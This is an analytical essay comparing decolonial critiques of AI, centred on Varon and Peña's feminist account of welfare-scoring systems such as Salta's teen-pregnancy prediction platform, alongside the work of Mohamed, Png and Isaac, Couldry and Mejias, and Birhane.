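# Joana Varon and Paz Peña's decolonial critique of AI compared with other decolonial accounts

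## What does it mean to call AI colonial, and who says so?

Decolonial critics of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that companies and governments build and use it in ways that continue the power relations of the European empires. Most of their writing dates from 2019 onwards, and four accounts have shaped much of it. Joana Varon, from Brazil, and Paz Peña, from Chile, write as feminists about the automation of social policy in Latin America. Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac write as researchers inside the AI field. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias have a theory of what they call data colonialism, and the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane writes about Western AI imported into Africa. All of them use the word "colonial", but not always in the same sense.

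### Colonialism and coloniality

Colonialism in the historical sense is direct rule of one people by another. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) characterise it by the taking of territory, the exploitation of nature and human labour, and direct control of social structures. Such rule usually ends at a definite date, but coloniality continues. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used the term "coloniality of power" for patterns of power that colonial rule set up and that remained after independence.

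Race is central to Quijano's account. The philosopher María Lugones, who both explains and criticises Quijano, retells his argument in *Heterosexualism and the Colonial / Modern Gender System* (2007). In her retelling, conquerors have always placed themselves above the conquered, but European expansion turned that ranking into a supposed fact of biology. A defeated people may later win, but the belief that they are inferior by nature remains after the conquering army leaves. The ranking also determined who did what work, with wage labour going almost exclusively to white Europeans and slavery and servitude to others. Quijano therefore distinguishes colonialism, which need not involve racist relations of power, from coloniality, which always does.

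Mohamed and colleagues distinguish territorial decolonisation, which ends colonial rule, from structural decolonisation, which tries to undo the habits of economy, language and thought that colonial rule left behind. In writing on AI, "decolonial" nearly always refers to the structural kind.

A critic who has coloniality in mind can therefore call an AI system colonial even if no foreign power runs it. But many unfair systems have nothing to do with empire, so the critic has to show a colonial connection. Mohamed and colleagues count a case as colonial only if its inequalities can be shown historically to continue colonial ones. Couldry and Mejias make a different and bolder claim, that taking data is itself a new stage of colonialism.

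### Quijano's four domains

Quijano held that people struggle over four areas of life, "sex, labor, collective authority and subjectivity/intersubjectivity", together with their resources and products. Writers on AI mostly use a later wording: authority, economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge and subjectivity. Mohamed and colleagues use this wording, as does Alejandro Mayoral Baños in *Resisting Data Colonialism* (2023), a collective book from Tierra Común, a network of scholars and activists. The book calls the four areas together the "colonial matrix of power".

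**Authority** is control over who governs and on what terms. Empires exercised it through governors, monarchies and armies. A present-day example is Aadhaar, India's identity number, which relies on the largest biometric database in the world. In *Artificial intelligence and consent*, Varon and Peña (2021) draw on work by Silvia Masiero and Soumyo Das, who found that once anti-poverty programmes ran on such records, the records helped determine what a person was entitled to. The Indian state runs Aadhaar, so this is not colonialism. Whether it is coloniality depends on how far the state has kept the way its imperial predecessor counted and sorted its subjects.

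**Economy** covers land, labour and natural resources, and who profits from them. In 2017 the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who champions Chinese AI and is not a decolonial critic, predicted that most poorer countries would have to bargain with whichever power supplied their AI software, China or the United States, and would become economically dependent on it. Mohamed and colleagues quote this forecast as a possible example of coloniality. It describes an old trading pattern with AI software as the new good, but a forecast is weaker evidence than a trade record would be.

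Quijano has been criticised most sharply for his treatment of **gender and sexuality**, which he saw as a contest over sexual access and its products. Lugones finds this too narrow because it assumes that there are two biological sexes, that heterosexuality is the norm and that men rule, when these arrangements are part of what needs explaining. She argues that colonisers brought gender itself with them as a way of organising people and imposed it by force. The difference matters for AI. In 2018 the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock described how airport body scanners single out trans passengers. The operator presses a button for "male" or "female", and the software marks whatever departs from its model of that sex. It is hard to say what is colonial about the scanner on Quijano's narrower view, but on Lugones's view it is the sorting of passengers into those two categories.

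**Knowledge and subjectivity** concerns whose way of understanding the world counts as knowledge, and how people come to see themselves through it. Quijano tied this to measurement, arguing that capitalism needed a way of knowing that quantified things and separated them from the knower in order to control them, and that Europe imposed it everywhere as the only rational one. This argument helps explain why critics of data took up his work. The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* of 2020, which grew out of workshops in Honolulu with Māori, Cree, Lakota and other participants, gives an example from AI ethics. Much of that field recommends "human-centred" AI as the remedy for bias and harm. Many indigenous traditions do not place humans above other living beings, so for them the remedy is also based on someone else's philosophy.

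This literature also uses a second "matrix", which is easy to confuse with Quijano's because both have four parts. The matrix of domination is the Black feminist scholar Patricia Hill Collins's term for how oppressions of race, class and gender interlock. As Varon and Peña note, Collins divided the organisation of power into structural, disciplinary, hegemonic and interpersonal domains: roughly, institutions, the routines that administer and watch people, the ideas that make this seem normal, and everyday dealings between people. Her domains describe how control is exercised, whereas Quijano listed what is controlled. Collins did not build the concept as a theory of empire, but Varon and Peña include settler colonialism in what the matrix upholds, alongside capitalism, white supremacy and the norm that everyone is heterosexual and not trans.

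### The authors and their readers

Peña and Varon published the chapter *Decolonising AI* in 2019 in *Global Information Society Watch*, a report series of the Association for Progressive Communications. At the time, Varon was executive director of Coding Rights, a Brazilian organisation that works on technology and human rights from a feminist standpoint, and an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard. Peña was an independent consultant on technology, gender and human rights. Their 2021 article, in a special issue of the journal *Internet Policy Review* on feminist data protection, deals with consent in the "digital welfare state", a state that uses data and automated systems to allocate, monitor and police social benefits. They write for activists and for the public authorities that buy such systems. Varon published a chapter of her own in 2023 and a text with the artist and researcher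 Lucía Egaña Rojas in 2024, both without Peña.

Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, when *Decolonial AI* appeared in the journal *Philosophy and Technology*; Png was at the University of Oxford. They address "AI communities", meaning the people who research and build AI systems, including themselves. A disclaimer states that the opinions are their own, not their employers'. Even so, it is unusual for a critique of this kind to come from inside one of the companies it concerns.

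Couldry is a sociologist of media who made his career at the London School of Economics, and Mejias is a communication scholar at the State University of New York at Oswego. In 2019 they published a journal article, *Data Colonialism*, and a book, *The Costs of Connection*. A trade publisher released their second book, *Data Grab*, for general readers in 2024. They study the collection of data from daily life as a whole, and AI is only one part of that subject.

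Birhane's account began with a talk she gave in June 2019, while a doctoral candidate at University College Dublin, at CyFyAfrica, a technology policy conference in Tangier whose organisers wanted to centre the voices of young Africans. Speakers could afterwards submit to a journal run by one of the hosts, the Observer Research Foundation. Birhane recounts in *The Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2019) that the journal's editorial board found her piece too critical. The magazine *Real Life* then published this version. A longer, footnoted article, *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), followed in the law journal *SCRIPTed* in August 2020. Birhane ends it by addressing policymakers, governments and firms on the continent. She also presented her work to machine-learning researchers in a 2019 invited workshop talk, *Algorithmic Colonization*.

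### Who read whom

These authors were reading one another almost from the start. In their 2019 chapter, Peña and Varon quote Birhane's *Real Life* essay, published at most months earlier, on people treated "as mere raw data for processing", and cite Couldry and Mejias's article in the next footnote. A year later, Mohamed and colleagues cite both that article and *The Costs of Connection*, and state that their own term, algorithmic coloniality, builds on data colonialism. In 2021 Varon and Peña took the three headings that *Decolonial AI* uses to sort its cases (algorithmic oppression, exploitation and dispossession) and applied them to anti-poverty programmes. They also cited Couldry and Mejias again.

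Paola Ricaurte, an Ecuadorian scholar, published *Data Epistemologies, the Coloniality of Power, and Resistance* in 2019, in the same issue of *Television & New Media* as Couldry and Mejias's article. Mohamed and colleagues rely on Ricaurte, and so do Varon and Peña in 2021.

By 2023 some of these people were collaborating. Tierra Común, the network behind *Resisting Data Colonialism*, formed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, with Couldry and Mejias among its founders. Couldry wrote the book's introduction and co-wrote a chapter, Varon contributed chapter 5, and Ricaurte wrote a closing call to action. A small group of contributors drafted and edited the parts together in remote meetings over about a year. The book presents Varon's chapter as part of a common framework for resisting data colonialism, but her contribution doesn't mean she accepts the whole theory of data colonialism.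 The title page refers to "members and allies" of the network, and Couldry says the contributors have not tried to disguise their individual voices.

The reference list of *Decolonial AI* includes neither Birhane nor Peña and Varon. Dates don't fully explain this, because Birhane's essay had been public for six months when Mohamed and colleagues submitted their manuscript in January 2020, and Peña and Varon's 2019 chapter was out before the journal accepted the manuscript in May. Format doesn't explain it either, since Mohamed and colleagues freely cite magazine pieces and blog posts. None of the 42 footnotes in Birhane's 2020 article refers to any of the other three accounts. Varon and Peña quoted Birhane in 2019 but do not cite her in 2021.

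Birhane does not cite Quijano in 2020, and he is absent from the reference list of Varon and Peña's 2021 article, which draws the idea of coloniality from Ricaurte and from Mohamed and colleagues. Quijano's four domains are convenient for comparing the accounts, but only some of the authors were working from them.

Agreement among the four accounts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When Varon and Peña describe data in the same terms as Couldry and Mejias, they have often taken the terms from them. Birhane's 2020 article is the most independent of the four, so its agreement with Couldry and Mejias or *Decolonial AI* deserves more weight. But it is only partly independent, because Birhane, Peña and Varon, and Mohamed and colleagues all cite the same American critics, including Safiya Noble on racism in search engines and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Birhane and Peña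 and Varon even borrow the same line from O'Neil, that models or algorithms are opinions embedded in "mathematics" (Peña and Varon) or "code" (Birhane).

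## What do Varon and Peña argue, and what do gender and territory add?

### The platform in Salta

In March 2018, Microsoft and the government of Salta, a province in northern Argentina where almost half the population lives in poverty, presented the Plataforma Tecnológica de Intervención Social (Technological Platform for Social Intervention), software to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. Peña and Varon opened their 2019 GISWatch chapter with the platform, which has remained their central case. The model used records of 12,000 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. That April, the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, claimed on television that it could identify from a name and address, five or six years ahead, which girl was "86% predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy.

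The records covered matters such as ethnicity, disability, neighbourhood and whether the bathroom had hot water. *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023) reports that they apparently held nothing on contraception, sex education, abortion or sexual violence. Until 2018 Salta did not provide the comprehensive sex education that a 2007 national law required. The model could therefore link pregnancy to poverty, but it had no information about the most direct causes of pregnancy.

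The Laboratorio de Inteligencia Artificial Aplicada (LIAA) at the University of Buenos Aires examined the method, which a Microsoft engineer had posted online. It found that the developers had tested the model on records they had also used to train it. A model can pass such a test by memorising the answers, so the test overstated its accuracy. The data were also biased towards pregnancies among the poor, because many girls will not tell an interviewer about a pregnancy or an abortion, and better-off families had access to safe abortions. Urtubey was making claims about pregnancies years later, but the data showed only whether a girl was or had been pregnant at the time of the survey, so the 86 per cent is worth very little as a forecast.

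Urtubey, who opposed legal abortion, promoted the platform in the week that Argentina's Congress began hearings on legalising it. Fundación CONIN, whose founder testified against legalisation, helped to implement the platform. Peña and Varon argue that prediction gave opponents of abortion an excuse, since a state that can foresee pregnancies can claim that it prevents them and so doesn't need to legalise abortion. Hagerty and colleagues infer that officials designed the platform to counter the bill. The dates don't support that strong a claim, because a ministry official said that the tools relied mainly on data from 2016 and 2017, before the hearings. The evidence that Urtubey used the platform politically is stronger than the evidence that anyone built it for that purpose.

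The platform spread to the Argentine provinces of La Rioja, Chaco and Tierra del Fuego, to La Guajira in Colombia and, in a new version called Projeto Horus, to Brazil. What happened in Brazil is fairly clear because Varon and Peña filed information requests there for *Not My AI* (2022), their Feminist Internet Research Network report on a wider project of the same name. The Brazilian ministry signed an agreement with Microsoft in September 2019 for a six-month trial. By December 2020 the agreement had lapsed and the programme was not using the technology. The ministry could not supply a margin of error and could supply practically no results.

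The outcome in Salta is much less clear. In 2018 the World Wide Web Foundation, a digital rights organisation, urged the provincial ministry to publish a technical report and document the platform's effects, but the ministry did neither. In 2022 Al-Sibai, in *Final Predestination*, still could not find out what officials had done with the data. The platform's entry in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 188*, listed four reports in August 2026, none of them later than 2022. None of these sources shows whether Salta ever switched the platform off.

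Varon and Peña call the Brazilian trial "digital colonialism". A foreign company tested a product on poor families, and the agreement freed it from liability for any harm. They also ask whether Microsoft gained access to the welfare databases or trained its own systems on them, but their report does not settle either question. Microsoft cancelled an interview after receiving their list of questions.

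Hagerty and colleagues trace a different origin, *puericultura*, a eugenic theory of child-rearing that Argentine doctors and officials used in the early twentieth century to justify close surveillance of mothers. This is the kind of historical evidence that Mohamed, Png and Isaac ask for. But it comes from an independent republic, not from Spanish rule, and it counts as coloniality only if the doctors' eugenics continued the empire's racial ranking. There is some reason to think it did. CONIN's founder told Congress that Argentina was still an "empty country", a phrase he took from a nineteenth-century president, and the same idea had once served to justify bringing in European settlers.

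### Consent without the power to refuse

Varon and Peña's most developed argument concerns consent. Colombia's SISBÉN uses surveys to score people and determine who may deserve social benefits. Varon and Peña report in *Artificial intelligence and consent* that participants must also let the state share their data with other databases or risk losing their benefits.

Chile's Alerta Niñez (Childhood Alert) scored children by their risk of abuse, dropping out of school and other harms. A Chilean university and a New Zealand university built the pilot. They trained the model on data about children whose rights had already been violated, looking for family conditions that preceded the violations. Families had to sign a letter of acceptance to receive the programme's support. Those that declined could sign another letter, stating that they refused "in full knowledge of the potential benefits of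 this service".

Consent can make permissible what would otherwise be wrong, as with sex or a loan. Feminist writers on sexual consent have long insisted that it does so only if the person could have refused. Varon and Peña apply this idea to data, drawing on the French philosopher Geneviève Fraisse, who separates the consent a person chooses from the "consent" she merely endures, and on Sara Ahmed, for whom to be subordinate is to be "deprived of no". A mother who needs the benefit cannot refuse the survey, so her signature does not make the data collection right, but it still gives the state a legal basis for extracting her data.

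The argument about forced consent fits Colombia better than Chile. Chilean families could at least refuse in writing, though they then lost the support of that programme. The larger problem in Chile was that the software used records the ministry already held, so it could flag a child whose family had signed nothing. The state also didn't mention risk rankings when it asked families for consent. Some families therefore never consented to being scored, even under pressure.

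Data protection law already takes some account of unequal power. The preamble to the European Union's data protection regulation, a model for Brazil's law, warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance, particularly with a public authority. But an authority that cannot rely on consent can usually claim to act in the public interest. Varon and Peña anticipate this and ask whose interest a system serves if it automates old inequalities. They are concerned less with consent forms than with who gets to decide, so they propose that communities consent collectively.

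The developers of Alerta Niñez called public acceptance "social licence", a term that mining and other extractive industries made familiar. They thought it was easier to obtain in Chile because citizens were used to handing over data in return for benefits. They also recommended starting with newborns, since families have great need at that time and are open to help. The developers' own use of the term is some of the best evidence Varon and Peña have for comparing data collection with mining.

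The Chilean government argued that the score was one source of information among several and that staff made the final decision. Varon and Peña reply that people tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, but they concede that nobody had studied how Chilean caseworkers used the scores. The Inter-American Development Bank paid for a bias audit of the system, but the government refused to release the results.

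### Seven categories of oppressive AI

By April 2021, Varon and Peña had mapped 24 government systems in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay for their project notmy.ai. The systems dealt with courts, education, policing, social benefits and public health, and several were pilots. Varon and Peña found them through desk research and a questionnaire to digital rights groups, and kept those likely to harm gender equality. The map shows that such systems exist across the region, but it cannot be used to estimate how common harm is among all government uses of AI, and they do not claim that it can.

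Varon and Peña drew up seven categories from these cases and earlier criticism. The last column gives the evidence from Salta, Brazil or Chile relevant to each.

| Category | Meaning | Evidence from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of the poor | The state turns poverty into data in order to monitor and sort people | Salta collected its data mainly in low-income districts |
| Embedded racism | The system reproduces racial hierarchy | Chilean children's groups warned of stigma for indigenous and migrant families |
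| Patriarchal by design | The system assumes two sexes, heterosexuality and fixed roles | Salta gathered data only on girls and young women |
| Colonial extractivism of data bodies and territories | Companies take data and minerals for profit elsewhere | Brazil tested Microsoft's tool on the poor, with no liability for the company |
| Automation of neoliberal policies | Software narrows benefits to a target group to limit spending | Brazil's agreement aimed to "optimize resources" |
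| Precarious labour | Badly paid workers label and clean the data | None |
| Lack of transparency | Outsiders cannot check the system | Chile withheld its audit |

Varon and Peña conclude that Alerta Niñez "ticks most of the boxes" and that the platform in Salta and its Brazilian successor tick all of them. The conclusion about Salta and Brazil goes beyond their evidence. They describe no one who labelled data for the Salta platform and no mine that supplied materials for it, so their finding of precarious labour, and half of their finding of extractivism, rest on what is true of the AI industry in general. Only one of their categories explicitly refers to colonialism, and much of the literature behind the others concerns the United States. They acknowledge this and regard the Latin American cases as their contribution.

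Varon and Peña offer the categories as questions to ask before anyone builds a system, and expect others to adapt them to the place. In *Not My A.I* (2022), a discussion paper for Harvard, they object that debate about "ethical", "fair" or "human-centered" AI misses the overall picture. A fairer version of the Salta model, built with better data and properly tested, would still have produced a list of poor girls.

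### What gender adds

In their feminist reading of the Salta platform, Peña and Varon point out that a database of only girls makes pregnancy the girls' fault, "as if a child could be conceived without a sperm". The youngest girls were ten, an age at which pregnancy can only result from sexual violence. For these children, the platform was in effect estimating the risk of rape and attributing it to the victim's characteristics.

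In 2021, Varon and Mariah Rafaela Silva studied Brazilian agencies that use facial recognition to confirm people's identity before giving them access to public services. The agencies disclosed little about accuracy, and the figures that existed did not break down errors by group. Tests elsewhere had shown that such software fails more often on some groups than others. Without that breakdown, the agencies could not tell whether they were shutting out transgender people.

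Varon adds a theory of empire, which neither case needs, in her 2023 chapter in *Resisting Data Colonialism*. She takes up Lugones's view that gender is a colonial import, known as the "coloniality of gender". In Varon's account, colonisation dehumanised women of colour and defined white women as fragile and domestic. It also suppressed ways of life that did not divide everyone into two sexes. She argues that this process "continues via data categorizations today". The two buttons on the airport scanner would be an example.

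The argument depends on what existed before the conquest, and Varon's examples of this are uneven. Her best evidence comes from letters by colonisers who were hostile but present, and who described Tupinambá women who fought as warriors and lived with wives. She also calls the Aymara of the Andes matriarchal because women manage trade and cash, but she cites no source, and this shows that women had economic responsibility, not that they ruled. She presents Clara Camarão as an indigenous woman resisting European invasion, but Camarão lived in the seventeenth century, more than a hundred years after the Portuguese arrived, and fought on their side against the Dutch.

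Some decolonial scholars dispute the larger claim. The anthropologist Rita Segato, who builds on Quijano, argues that indigenous societies had what she calls a low-intensity patriarchy before conquest. In her account, men had more prestige, but women had their own sphere with real political weight. Colonial rulers made the hierarchy far harsher by negotiating with the men and reducing the women's sphere to a private matter. Varon also relies on the Nigerian sociologist Oyèrónké Oyěwùmí, who argues, partly from the language of the Oyo Yoruba, that they had no gender hierarchy before colonisation. Bibi Bakare-Yusuf has replied that the lack of gendered words in a language does not prove that its speakers had no gendered power relations.

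Segato's version seems safer, and much of Varon's argument holds even if we accept it. If colonisers made a looser gender arrangement strict, software that enforces the strict version can still continue their work. But if Segato is right, we can't expect patriarchy to disappear along with what the colonisers imposed.

Varon also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the distant past. She writes that murders of women, police killings of black youths and the assassination of indigenous leaders recur with "tragic periodicity", and that the communities affected already have plenty of data about them. Governments fail to act because they lack political will, so a government that responds by collecting more data has misunderstood the problem, perhaps deliberately.

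### What territory adds

In 2019, Peña and Varon mentioned land only in passing, remarking that progress ultimately means "exploitation of bodies and territories". By the time of the Feminist Internet Research Network report, land had become part of a category. Varon and Peña list the lithium of Argentina, Bolivia and Chile, and the tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold of the Amazon, as materials for electronic devices. Peña had by then written about lithium with Danae Tapia, and the two complained that human rights groups working on digital technology had almost entirely ignored its ecological impact. Peña returned to the subject in a book, *Tecnologías para un planeta en llamas* ("Technologies for a planet in flames", 2023).

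Varon and Egaña Rojas state the critique most fully in their manifesto *The compost engineers and/sus saberes lentos* (2024; the Spanish means "their slow knowledges"). They follow the hardware from mines in Africa and South America to factories in Asia, on to users mostly in the global North, and back to poorer countries as toxic waste. Refiners that supply Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have traded gold from illegal mines on Kayapó, Munduruku and Yanomami land. A large data centre in the United States can use between one and five million gallons of water a day, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people. On this view, the mine and the river are as much a part of the AI system as the model is, and an audit of the software alone covers only a small part of that system.

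Varon and Egaña Rojas also write of "the exploitation of bodies-territories". The term comes from the Latin American feminist idea of *cuerpo-territorio*, or body-territory, which holds that a community's land and its women's bodies form one whole, so that violence against either harms both. Lorena Cabnal, a Maya-Xinka feminist from Guatemala, developed a version of it amid conflicts over mining. The manifesto uses the term only in passing, when discussing the harm behind efficient machines. But Varon has repeatedly paired bodies with land in her writing since 2019, which explains why a report on welfare software has a category that covers both data and minerals.

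Salta offers a better illustration than any Varon and Peña give, but their account of it leaves out the Wichí, an indigenous people who are fighting for land they have lost to cattle ranches and soybean farms. According to Hagerty and colleagues, "territorial agents" went from house to house recording interviews and GPS positions, including in an area where most residents were Wichí. A provincial minister called the Wichí "the most fragile ethnic group living in the province". The state was gathering intimate data on families whose most urgent dispute was over land.

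It is hard to say how much of this damage AI causes. Batteries for vehicles take far more lithium than computing does, and gold goes mainly into jewellery and investment. Most of the manifesto's examples concern electronics in general. Damage from data centres is easier to attribute to AI, since companies now build many of them for it. It is also easier to locate, because their water comes from a particular river or aquifer. Residents of Cerrillos in Chile, who opposed a Google data centre, could name the place whose water was at risk.

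### From "emancipatory AI" to compost

In 2019 Peña and Varon still wanted to build AI, and proposed an "emancipatory AI" that would embody transfeminist values. Coding Rights ran workshops with a card game, later called the Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies, in which players imagined tools based on values such as consent, autonomy and decentralisation.

By 2021, Varon and Peña were arguing that in systems like Alerta Niñez there was "no bias to be corrected, nor fairness to be reached", and that one should begin by asking "does this system deserve to be built?" They took the question from Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, two scholars of technology and law. In 2022 they still maintained that AI systems could carry transfeminist values, but they now wanted the case for building a system to be made before anyone discussed its design.

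Varon and Egaña Rojas, writing without Peña, went further in 2024 and gave up the term "artificial intelligence". They trace it to military research and to Western science fiction, with its fantasies of empty lands and backward natives. They argue that calling a machine intelligent requires counting something else as stupid, and that this includes bodies, care work, slowness and the knowledge of indigenous peoples. They instead offer the figure of "compost engineers", after the organisms that turn waste into soil, and a prototype meant to reconnect people with the ways fungi, roots and other living things respond to one another.

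Varon and Peña's history is loose. They say that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded AI from 1956, two years before the agency existed. The origins of the term "artificial intelligence" also do not determine how people use it now. The case for dropping the term is stronger when it rests on the term's effects. A ministry that buys "artificial intelligence" seems to be buying something cleverer than its own social workers. "A statistical model trained on a household survey" would be less likely to give that impression.

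Their manifesto also extends the critique from welfare scoring to generative AI. Varon and Egaña Rojas object that companies trained models such as ChatGPT on other people's work without crediting them, that badly paid workers label the data, and that the output doesn't show its sources. The last objection has weakened, since chatbots that search the web now link to pages they use, but those links don't credit the texts used for training. Varon and Egaña Rojas doubt that any technology for using such models could be decolonial or ecofeminist while companies keep developing them this way.

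Some of the earlier critique does not apply to generative AI. A chatbot does not rank poor families, the critique's best-documented victims, unless a ministry sets it to do so, and most of its users could stop using it without losing a welfare benefit. The argument about forced consent therefore applies poorly to them. It applies better to the writers and artists whose work is in the training data, although their complaint is that nobody asked for their consent, and it would apply fully to someone who had to use a chatbot to receive a pension. Precarious labour and the extraction of minerals and water are much easier to document for generative AI than in Salta, where Varon and Peña had no direct evidence of them.

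## What do the other three accounts say is colonial about AI?

### Algorithmic coloniality

Varon and Peña borrowed three headings from Mohamed and colleagues: algorithmic oppression, exploitation and dispossession. These cover far more than welfare. Oppression means that automated systems extend injustices that subordinate one social group to another. Exploitation means that the industries around AI profit unfairly from people who are often already marginalised. Dispossession means that rules and policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a minority at the majority's expense. Mohamed and colleagues sort five "sites of coloniality" under these headings.

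| Heading | Site | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oppression | Algorithmic decision systems | Hate-speech filters mark Black and queer vernacular as toxic |
| Exploitation | Ghost work, the hidden labelling of training data | Some companies have prisoners do the labelling |
| Exploitation | Beta-testing | Cambridge Analytica tried out election tools in Nigeria and Kenya |
| Dispossession | National policies and AI governance | India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a 2019 G20 declaration on data flows that they felt ignored their interests |
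| Dispossession | International social development | "AI for Good" projects treat the people they serve paternalistically |

Companies, governments and international bodies in what Mohamed and colleagues call metropoles, or centres of power, take labour, legal protection or a say in the rules, depending on the site. They take these from people on the periphery, which can lie inside a rich country. For instance, the American data company Palantir tried out predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval. Mohamed and colleagues warn that this model can reduce real lives to "the West and the rest". Their own G20 example supports the warning, because three countries on the periphery were able to refuse.

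According to Mohamed and colleagues, the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica beta-tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, meaning that it tried out early versions there to find their faults. It intended to use the tools later in the United States and Britain, and chose Nigeria and Kenya partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. Mohamed and colleagues call this "ethics dumping", the export of harmful or unethical practices to vulnerable populations and poorer countries. They compare it to the British Empire's use of its colonies as laboratories for medicine and science. They also ask why the company became an international scandal only once it had affected Western democracies.

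The dates don't quite fit this story. The work in Nigeria could have been a rehearsal for the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election, both in 2016, but the 2017 election in Kenya came after them. *Decolonial AI* also leaves out that supporters of the sitting president hired the company in both countries, so some Africans were its clients, though many more were its test subjects. Neither point refutes the charge of ethics dumping, which concerns where the company chose to take its risks. The colonial connection is also fairly strong, since a British company was working in two former British colonies.

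The connection is looser in the American cases. Mohamed and colleagues connect nineteenth-century gynaecological experiments on enslaved women to the Tuskegee syphilis study, and then to predictive policing. All three involve racism, but Mohamed and colleagues do not show how one practice led to the next, which their own standard of historical continuity seems to require.

They treat gender mainly as one kind of bias among several. They mention recruitment software that discriminated against women, for example, but none of their three headings depends on gender. Physical land hardly appears. They take up only structural decolonisation, and by "digital territories" they mean the spaces that the internet and connected devices create, which can become "sites of extraction and exploitation" as land did.

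This use of "territory" sets Mohamed and colleagues apart from Varon and Peña, whose category of colonial extractivism covers minerals as well as data. A reader could apply all three of Mohamed and colleagues' headings to an AI system without asking where the metal in its servers came from.

### Data colonialism

Mohamed and colleagues look for what remains of the old colonialism in AI, while Couldry and Mejias think a new one has begun. Other scholars had used "data colonialism" as a metaphor, but in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2021) insist that they mean it literally. They argue that extracting value through data is an appropriation of resources "on a par with the landgrab" that began historical colonialism.

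The resource is human life, in the form of data. Couldry and Mejias's examples are a worker whose employer tracks and scores every movement, a child whose mistakes an educational platform permanently records, and a woman whose fitness app sells her information. They call the spaces where this happens "data territories", which are built so that whatever people do there becomes data under the owner's control. The owners are mostly corporations, with one centre of power in the West and another in China. Because the resource exists wherever people live, anyone can lose out, including people in rich countries.

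Couldry and Mejias call the appropriation of data colonialism, rather than just capitalism, for a historical reason. Colonial appropriation came first and capitalism grew out of it, because slavery and the plantation supplied industrial capitalism with raw materials and with methods of managing people. They expect the appropriation of data to lay the foundations for another stage of capitalism in the same way. In the *Preface for The Costs of Connection*, they concede that this stage is still too new to name reliably, so their boldest claim is partly a forecast.

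In *Data Grab*, Mejias and Couldry (2024) take a four-part scheme from strategy video games: explore, expand, exploit, exterminate. European colonisers explored the world for places they could control, expanded by founding colonies, and exploited them through a trading system that favoured the colonisers. They exterminated their opponents and whole ways of life. On this view, technology companies explore and expand into shopping, friendship, health and the home. They exploit what they find by turning it into advertising, profiles and predictions.

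Mejias and Couldry recognise that the fourth stage is hard to match. They put the deaths of indigenous people in the Americas alone at 175 million. They compare the monopolies of the big technology companies with slower kinds of destruction, such as the ruin of India's spinners and weavers by cheap British cloth. But they describe economic and cultural extermination by these companies as a potential consequence, so the fourth stage is a warning about the future. They also point out that one person in three lived under colonial rule as late as 1945, and that about one in three now has a Facebook account. Colonial subjects, however, could not opt out as Facebook users can.

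Their comparison between colonial contracts and terms of service is more successful. Spanish conquerors read indigenous people a text they could not understand, the Requerimiento, which told them to accept Spanish rule and the superiority of the Church or face dispossession and enslavement. Couldry and Mejias see a parallel in the terms and conditions that people accept with a click and could not understand even if they tried, since in both cases a formality makes the taking look like an agreement.

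Varon and Peña criticize consent for a different reason, which is that people may be unable to refuse. A mother in Colombia might understand every word of the SISBÉN form and still have no choice but to agree, so a clearer form would not help her. Couldry and Mejias come closer to this view in a 2024 interview with Anna D'Alton of the LSE Review of Books, where they say that companies often obtain consent through market pressure.

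Couldry and Mejias have since extended the theory to government and to generative AI. In February 2025, *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (Couldry and Mejias, 2025) applied it to the Department of Government Efficiency under Elon Musk. They argued that the aim there was "not merely to make money by tracking what users do", and that the alliance between Musk and President Trump made sense within colonial history. The comparison has some merit, since the East India Company and its rivals also worked closely with their rulers. But the American government was dealing with its own citizens, so "colonial" here means something far from the rule of one people by another.

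In a keynote in Bremen that October, Couldry argued that AI companies are capturing all human communication and creativity, and that even the questions people ask a chatbot become training data. The media scholar Axel Bruns summarised the talk in *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Booksellers listed Couldry's *Predatory AI* (2026), on the "corporate capture of the human mind", for release in late November.

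### Does the theory stretch "colonialism" too far?

The media scholars María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord objected in 2019 that data collection lacks the brutal physical violence of colonialism, and that "data extractivism" describes it well enough. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonisers always used many methods, including legal and scientific ones. They see colonialism as, at its core, a view of the world's resources as something a few people have a right to claim. Segura and Waisbord's position seems stronger, because if a global appropriation can be colonial without conquest or foreign rule, it is hard to say which global industry would not count.

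They also doubted that data extraction would spread through Latin America as it had in Europe and North America, because the region's infrastructure was less developed. Couldry and Mejias reply that American companies are trying to change this, citing Projeto Horus, the Brazilian successor to the Salta platform, as one example. This is a poor example because that trial had lapsed by the end of 2020.

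The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* raises a different problem, the sharp line between colonisers and colonised. Colonial rule was obvious to the people under it, whereas data harvesting is mostly invisible to those it affects. Users also enjoy their devices, and more than half of Americans are invested in the big technology companies through shares, funds or pensions. The essay suggests that users in rich countries are more like creoles, both exploited and beneficiaries, than a conquered people. It does accept that the word "empire" can rouse people to act.

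Couldry and Mejias had already conceded part of this to D'Alton. They said there was no one-to-one match between the old colonialism and the new, that "we personally may even benefit", and that the harm falls hardest on colonialism's traditional victims. This answers the charge that they treat everyone's losses as equal, but it doesn't explain why a comfortable user in London, who loses some privacy and gains a pension, is colonised at all.

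Historians have a related worry. In *Uneven development*, a commentary on another scholar's work, Halpern accepts that colonial habits still shape data systems but cautions against "historical flattening", and asks for studies of particular colonies and their archives instead of broad analogies between empires and platforms. Couldry and Mejias accept that data extraction takes different forms in different places, but maintain that the companies' ambitions are global, so a theory confined to local cases would miss what the cases have in common. That is a fair defence of having a general theory, but the theory still needs detailed studies to draw on.

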